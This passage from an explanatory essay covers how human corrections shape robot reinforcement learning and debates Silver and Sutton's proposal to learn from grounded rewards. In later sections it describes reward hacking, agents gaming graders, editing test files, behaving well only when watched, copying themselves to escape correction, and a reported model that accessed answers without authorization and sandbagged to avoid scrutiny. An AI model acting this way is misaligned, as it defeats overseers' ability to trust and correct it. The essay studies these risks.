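Amin and colleagues say that the positive label is reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". But they acknowledge that an expert taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot new solutions, and leave details such as speed to practice.

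Short-term results can be a poor way to judge a correction. Recovering from a mistake takes time, so a sensible correction, like flattening the shirt, can have a negative advantage. The value function may also be unreliable in situations the robot has rarely seen. And the person may be protecting something the reward leaves out, such as a delicate fabric.

However, the rule gives the same label to clumsy or unnecessary corrections. The mathematical argument for the method guarantees an improvement over the behaviour in the training data if actions with a higher advantage are more likely to get the positive label. The argument doesn't cover this rule, which gives corrections that label whatever their advantage.

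Suppose the farmer's robot learned this way. Its quick crossings of the tall grass would be labeled positive because they saved time. If the farmer took over and steered it along the gravel, that route would be labeled positive too. When conditioned on a positive label at the edge of the grass, the policy could choose either route, depending partly on how many examples it had of each. The training wouldn't establish whether the farmer was wrong about the robot or wanted to save the hay.

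Corrections can also distort the labels on the robot's own actions, because the value function learns from attempts that people rescued. If an expert usually steps in after a bad grasp and the attempt then succeeds, the value function may underestimate how harmful a bad grasp is when the robot works alone.

### Marking the robot's replaced actions as bad

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a robot model whose version of RECAP also marks every correction as positive. A second training method, CFG-DAgger, gives the person even more authority and needs no value function. When the robot is close to failing, the operator pauses it and picks an earlier moment in the recording. The robot retraces its movements to that point, and the operator shows it a better way to continue. The method labels the operator's segment positive and the robot segment it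 replaces negative, regardless of how the attempt ends.

The team tested both methods by having the robot plug in an Ethernet cable. CFG-DAgger succeeded in 70 per cent of 30 trials and the RECAP version in 60 per cent, a difference of only three successes. The gap was wider, 0.90 against 0.67, on a score that also gave credit for grasping the cable and passing it between the arms. But Meituan's RECAP version left failed attempts out of policy training, so this isn't a direct test of the original RECAP.

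Pairing two continuations from the same starting point makes it easier to see what the person changed. But the labels assume that the robot was wrong throughout the replaced segment, when some of its movements may have been fine. Meituan's RECAP version makes a similar assumption, since its value function counts the robot's path up to the intervention as a failed attempt. In both cases the robot might have recovered without help, but the intervention prevents anyone from finding out, as it does when the farmer presses stop.

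### How people actually correct robots

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested common assumptions about corrections. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they wanted to. The team scored the actions with value functions trained separately on the results of each task.

The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. People had usually stepped in because progress had stalled or reversed over a longer period. Their corrections scored lower than human demonstrations and no higher than the actions the fully trained robot preferred in the same situations. Some of this gap may come from people aiming for a different solution, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. The study was small, and expert operators working with real robots may do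 better.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. Their method adds a bonus b to the reward for each corrected action, but trains two value functions:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_optimistic(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

The arrows show the target for each estimate. The policy learns from the second estimate, so it tries actions like the person's. Future value in both targets comes from the first estimate, which contains no bonus. With a single value function, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover, and the robot could learn to get into trouble because a person would then step in. As corrections become rarer, the bonus has less influence and the policy comes to depend mainly on the results of the task.

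The method still includes a small incentive to copy corrections. In tests with two-armed robots, it succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying corrections succeeded in none. On pouring coffee beans, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three. The team didn't compare its method with RECAP.

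Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, give corrections different weights for different parts of a movement. A network predicts the person's correction and how much it is likely to vary in each of the D dimensions of the action. The policy then has to keep

ρ = (1 / D) Σ_j (a_j − â_j)² / σ_j²

below a limit, where a_j is the policy's action, â_j is the predicted correction and σ_j is its expected variation. Suppose people's corrections vary by 1 millimetre in height but by 10 millimetres sideways. A 2-millimetre departure from the person's height adds 4 to the sum, while the same departure sideways adds 0.04. The robot therefore follows the person closely on height and can use its own experience to improve the sideways position.

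Across three real tasks and one simulated one, Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time. With the same amount of practice, RLT, a later Physical Intelligence method that Xu, Springenberg and colleagues describe in *RL Token*, succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 96.7 per cent on the phone-charging task, where Zhao and colleagues' method had reached 100 per cent. So the main benefit of their method on that task was faster learning.

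But if operators share a mistaken belief about how hard the robot can press, they would all correct the robot in the same way, and the method would then let it deviate least from those mistaken corrections.

### Robots that copy their own successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a training method that stops using human corrections after an initial stage. Up to 96 robots practised a task at the same time, while operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. For each failure, software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched successful attempts for similar moments. The robots then trained more heavily on the actions that had worked at those moments, and never copied actions from failed attempts.

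The team tested the results on two robots that had not been used for practice. Average success on five tasks was 36.3 per cent after demonstrations, 81.0 per cent after human corrections, and 97.3 per cent after training on the robots' own successes during practice. Corrections produced the larger gain in percentage points, and the robots' own experience then removed most of the remaining failures.

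The team also trained a version of RECAP from the same starting point. It successfully packed a phone and its accessories into a box 75.0 per cent of the time, down from 79.2 per cent before the extra training. The robots that learned from their own successes reached 98.3 per cent. People controlled the robot in 58 per cent of the frames in the older part of RECAP's data for this task, and all of those frames counted as good.

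This doesn't show that the corrections caused the drop. The RECAP version had only one round of practice with 458 new attempts, whereas the fleet of 96 robots worked for about 660 robot-hours. The RECAP version's starting model also lacked the pre-training with advantage labels that Amin and colleagues used. The other method's results also depended on fleet size. It reached 86.7 per cent on the packing task with 16 robots, but with eight it did worse than it had before the practice.

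### Errors in the advantage labels

RECAP can also go wrong without any human mistake if the value function misjudges an action. *SimPT* (2026) points out that the standard method trains the value function on the same attempts it later scores, so it can memorize them. In one example, the predicted value rose before the gripper had closed on an object, which gave the credit to movements before the grasp.

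The proposed remedy divides the attempts into five groups and scores each group with a value function trained on the other four. It then smooths out short-term fluctuations in the predictions. The success rate rose from 76.50 to 79.36 per cent over 1,400 trials of each version, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller test, the corrected labels led to success in 24 of 25 scenarios, and the standard labels in 18.

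Practice can also become repetitive. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores mainly through random variation and human intervention. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) sorted demonstrations into six styles and had the robot practise with different ones. They built on Evo-RL, which, like RECAP, alternates between collecting attempts and retraining. Evo-RL alone had raised success from 75 to 90 per cent at folding clothes and from 70 to 90 per cent at wiping a table. Adding the styles raised both to 95 per cent, which is one more success in 20 trials on each task.

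Other teams have extended RECAP. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds a world model that predicts both future states and value, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the advantage labels to humanoid robots in shops. However, comparisons with the original are difficult. Physical Intelligence's code wasn't available when *RePO-VLA* (2026) was submitted, so that paper adapted an open-source reproduction of RECAP and concluded that neither method was better overall. A poor result for RECAP in another laboratory may therefore reflect the reproduction or limited practice.

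### Who decides what counts as success

People set the robot's goal, however much it practises. Amin and colleagues had raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, then combined the ratings into a single success label. They also set the time limits and chose a reward that favours speed. If the raters overlook a stain or a torn seam, nothing else in training teaches the value function that it matters.

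Changing the definition of success can change the robot's behaviour. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. The shirt started in a position that often led the robot to fold it the wrong way. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The paper's main text says the robot learned this without corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. It therefore isn't clear that the success label alone changed the robot's behaviour.

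Strict definitions of success also affect comparisons with people. In the fleet trials, six human operators steering the robots succeeded at packing the phone box 75.0 per cent of the time, well below the trained robots. But the rules required a fixed order of steps and counted more than eight seconds without progress as a failure. An operator who put the charger in before the cable would have failed, even if the finished box was perfect. The robots were better at following that procedure, but the procedure may not matter to someone who only wants the phone packed.

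## The proposal to replace human judgement with rewards from experience

Even the fleet of robots that learned from its own successes needed operators to judge every attempt. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to depend much less on such judgements. They predict that agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver is known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), an online article about the idea.

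Silver and Sutton claim that human judges limit agents' capabilities, and that people can still steer agents that learn from measured results. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second, which is about safety.

### Judging an action before its result

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a plan and that judgement becomes the reward before anyone has tried the plan. The agent can't learn a better strategy if the expert doesn't recognize that it is better, because the expert will mark it down. For example, if the farmer scores routes on a map, a robot that proposes crossing the tall grass loses points every time, even if it could have crossed easily.

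The proposal is to replace human judgement with *grounded rewards*, which come from signals in the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert's rating of the recipe would not be grounded, because the expert is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

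Waiting for the result would also help interpret the farmer's mark, because a farmer who still objects after a successful crossing probably isn't worried about the robot getting stuck. But by then the robot has already flattened the hay.

### Where experience has beaten human judgement

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems have performed far better.

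In these settings the reward is almost identical to the goal. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows (although somebody still has to state the theorem correctly). Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents didn't move from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They expect that agents that can use computers, sensors and laboratory equipment will, because the world is full of things to measure.

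RECAP's robot got faster at folding T-shirts by practising without corrections, which gives this some support outside games and proofs. Silver and Sutton also make a good historical argument. An agent that had learned physics only from the experts of 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newtonian terms and would have needed experiments to find where those terms fail.

The case is weaker when results are slow or hard to trace to an action. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working against global warming could take its reward from carbon dioxide levels. But the effect of almost anything a single agent did would be too small to separate from other causes, so the agent would learn very little from the measurement. It would probably need a forecast from an expert or a model to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

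### Letting users choose the measurements

An agent that maximizes a single measurement is hard to steer towards whatever a user happens to want. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and produce one number. In a simple version, that number could be a weighted sum:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_n m_n.

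Here the m's are measurements and the w's are weights that the network sets. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might give weight to heart rate, sleep and steps. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the software adjusts the network in response. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, in which the agent learns to maximize the current reward and user feedback changes the reward itself. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

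Suppose the farmer's robot starts with a reward that deducts one point per minute. Crossing the grass is four minutes faster than taking the gravel path, so it earns four more points. The farmer complains about the flattened hay, and the network adds a penalty of one point for each metre of hay crossed. If the strip is 10 metres wide, crossing is now six points worse than going round. This comes close to separating belief from wish, which the farmer's original mark did not do.

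But the network can only weight what the robot measures. A camera could probably detect flattened hay. If the farmer objects because the field belongs to a neighbour, the robot has no relevant measurement unless somebody gives it a map of the boundaries.

### The safety claims

Silver and Sutton expect their proposal to have some safety benefits, but they accept that it would also increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

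Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that keeps learning can adapt to changes, such as broken hardware. It could also notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and behave differently. They also argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent is rewarded for making paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them, and add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

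"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also suggests that the time needed for physical experiments, such as drug trials, may slow AI self-improvement. This would slow only research that needs such experiments. AlphaProof generated 100 million proofs without any, and much AI research is done entirely on computers.

### Why feedback may not make an agent care

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, agrees that agents could become extremely capable by learning from experience. He argues that Silver and Sutton's plan for steering them would fail because adjusting an agent's reward in response to a person's feedback doesn't make the agent care about that person.

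His argument starts from *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. If a fitness assistant's reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the assistant could earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A sufficiently powerful assistant could also force the user to exercise. A language tutor could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Designers can change the measurement when they discover a trick, but the new one may allow other tricks. Byrnes imagines a system that can combine 100 measurements in any proportion. If a powerful agent would do harm by maximizing every possible combination, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

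Making the user's satisfaction the main goal has the same weakness, because the agent receives satisfaction as a signal that it can raise by deceiving or pressuring the user.

The farmer's robot could face a mild version of this problem. Suppose the network can't detect flattened hay, so the robot loses 10 points for each complaint instead. Crossing the grass still saves four minutes, so the robot gains by crossing whenever the chance of a complaint is below 40 per cent. In daylight the farmer notices the damage and complains 80 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is eight points and the robot takes the gravel path. At night the farmer connects the damage with the robot only 10 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is one point and the robot crosses the grass. A farmer who watches it only by day would conclude that it had learned to protect the hay.

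Byrnes also doubts that noticing human distress would make an agent safer, because what the agent does with that information depends on its goals. Hunters, for example, use their understanding of what animals want to help kill them. Most people mind when others suffer because they have innate social drives, and Silver and Sutton's proposal contains nothing that would play the same role.

The most serious part of the objection is that correction by trial and error may fail with a more capable agent. Today, engineers who see a simulated racing boat going in circles to collect points can change its reward. But an agent that plans well enough could foresee the change and treat it as an obstacle. It could behave well while people are watching, or copy itself to another computer, and changing the reward afterwards would be too late. On this view, years of successful corrections would be weak evidence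 that the method will work on such an agent.

Byrnes means this to apply to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He is less worried about current chatbots, which get much of their behaviour from human text. He thinks that some reward function would probably produce an agent with real concern for people, but that nobody yet knows how to write it. He therefore objects that Silver and Sutton's plan lacks this essential part, but he doesn't claim that learning from experience can never be safe.

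### Replies to the objection

One reply is that reward hacking would also make agents less useful. An AI researcher that writes convincing papers about methods that don't work is of little use, so companies may have to solve the problem before their agents become very capable. Byrnes answers that people can delay the reward until they are sure of the result. An owner could give an agent $100,000 and promise a reward if it turns this into $1 billion, then spend a year checking for misconduct before giving the reward. That could produce a highly competent agent that behaves well only as long as it can't seize the reward.

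This answer seems right about motives, but the checking would probably be harder than it implies. If the agent is better at hiding misconduct than the owner is at finding it, a year may not be enough.

Another reply is that an agent early in training is too weak to pressure anybody, so it would be punished whenever it tried and might form lasting good habits. Byrnes responds that a capable agent keeps exploring and can outgrow an early lesson. For example, a chess program learns that losing its queen is usually bad, but later learns when to sacrifice it.

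However, Byrnes agrees that an agent needn't want the reward signal itself. Many people refuse an addictive drug even though they know how rewarding it would be, because they judge it by what they value now. Similarly, an agent might value its user's fitness and refuse to tamper with the tracker. The difficulty is making sure that training teaches the agent to value fitness instead of high readings.

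People could also limit what an agent can do, for example by resetting its memory so that it can't learn over time how to defeat the safeguards. Or they could reward only short-term results, which would give it less reason to scheme. Both measures might make an agent safer without improving its motives. But Silver and Sutton want experience to produce an agent that keeps learning for years and pursues distant goals, and these measures would remove much of that.

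### Testing whether models follow the grader

Researchers can test part of the objection on current models. During reinforcement learning, a process called a grader scores the model's outputs. The model could learn to do what its users or developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what people want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that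 users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the alternative),

where R is how often the copy uses style f. If the copies use it 90 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

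The opposing preferences are necessary because a model that learns only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a model might recognize them as a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks its results showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

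The team then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law at later stages. The increase was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

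Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Training stage | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
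|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned from the documents. The larger change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made the model much more honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task completed. This suggests that good behaviour in a test can depend on what a model believes the test rewards.

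Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by changing the files that tested their code. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

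These findings are relevant to Silver and Sutton's proposal, which counts running code and observing the result as experience. Training on results didn't make these models side with people, and may have made them side with the grader. But the o3 findings come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the documents may have changed other things about the models besides their beliefs. The experiments also don't show a model manipulating its users.

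Højmark and colleagues do cite one incident closer to what Byrnes predicts. Anthropic reported that a version of its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that a model can account for possible human checks when it cheats, though a single incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

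Human prejudgement isn't safe either. An agent graded by a reward model trained on people's opinions can learn to satisfy the model instead of serving those people. Replacing measured results with expert verdicts would change what the agent has to imitate or fake, but it wouldn't give the agent a better motive.

### Repairing a reward with human preferences

Silver and Sutton propose using feedback to correct a measured reward but don't test it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a related method in four simulations where a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour:

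| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Managing traffic | Counts average speed | Block a slip road so that other cars can't join the motorway |
| Setting pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict rules when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin | Puts too much weight on the cost of treatment | Sacrifice the patient's health to save money |
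| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Visit a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

Their method keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction, g:

r_repaired = r_original + g.

The agent first trains on the current reward. The software then pairs the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. A labeller picks the better of each pair, a network learns a correction to the reward, and the agent trains again. If the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method discourages any correction. Otherwise, it tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one.

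For the farmer's robot, the original reward might be −10 for a ten-minute trip through the grass and −14 for a trip on the gravel path. If the farmer prefers the gravel trip, the method could add a correction of −6 to the grass trip, lowering its reward to −16, and leave the gravel trip's reward unchanged. Because the farmer compares completed trips, a false belief about getting stuck should matter less, unless the farmer thinks the successful crossing was lucky.

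In all four simulations, the method did at least as well as every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from preferences alone, within the number of comparisons tested. It worked about as well when the reference policy was random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that, under idealized conditions, including error-free labels, once the agent's behaviour stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy.

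The repair has limits even in simulation. In the tomato task, slightly more labelling errors made no difference, but results got worse when the team doubled the noise, so that labellers who had judged a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time now did so 75 per cent of the time. The method also failed to produce near-optimal behaviour when the original reward was random. In the insulin task, the repaired reward worked at first, but the agent's performance eventually declined when it trained for much longer than it had during the repair. The repaired reward may still have had flaws that the agent needed more time to find.

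These experiments support Silver and Sutton's claim that feedback can correct a bad reward, at least when the reward is roughly right to begin with. They don't answer Byrnes's objection, because no real people took part. The software generated the labels from the true reward, so apart from random errors, they reflected what had actually happened, such as which plants were really dry in the tomato task. A person who saw only what the sprinkler made visible might have preferred the agent's trick, and the repair would then have reinforced it.

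People who use such a method therefore need to check results in a way the agent can't influence. The farmer could inspect the hay after a random half of the robot's night trips. If the farmer always notices and penalizes the damage during these inspections, the expected loss from a night crossing is at least five points, which is more than the four it saves. The robot would then take the gravel path at night too, but because of the inspections, and it might start crossing again if the farmer stopped inspecting.
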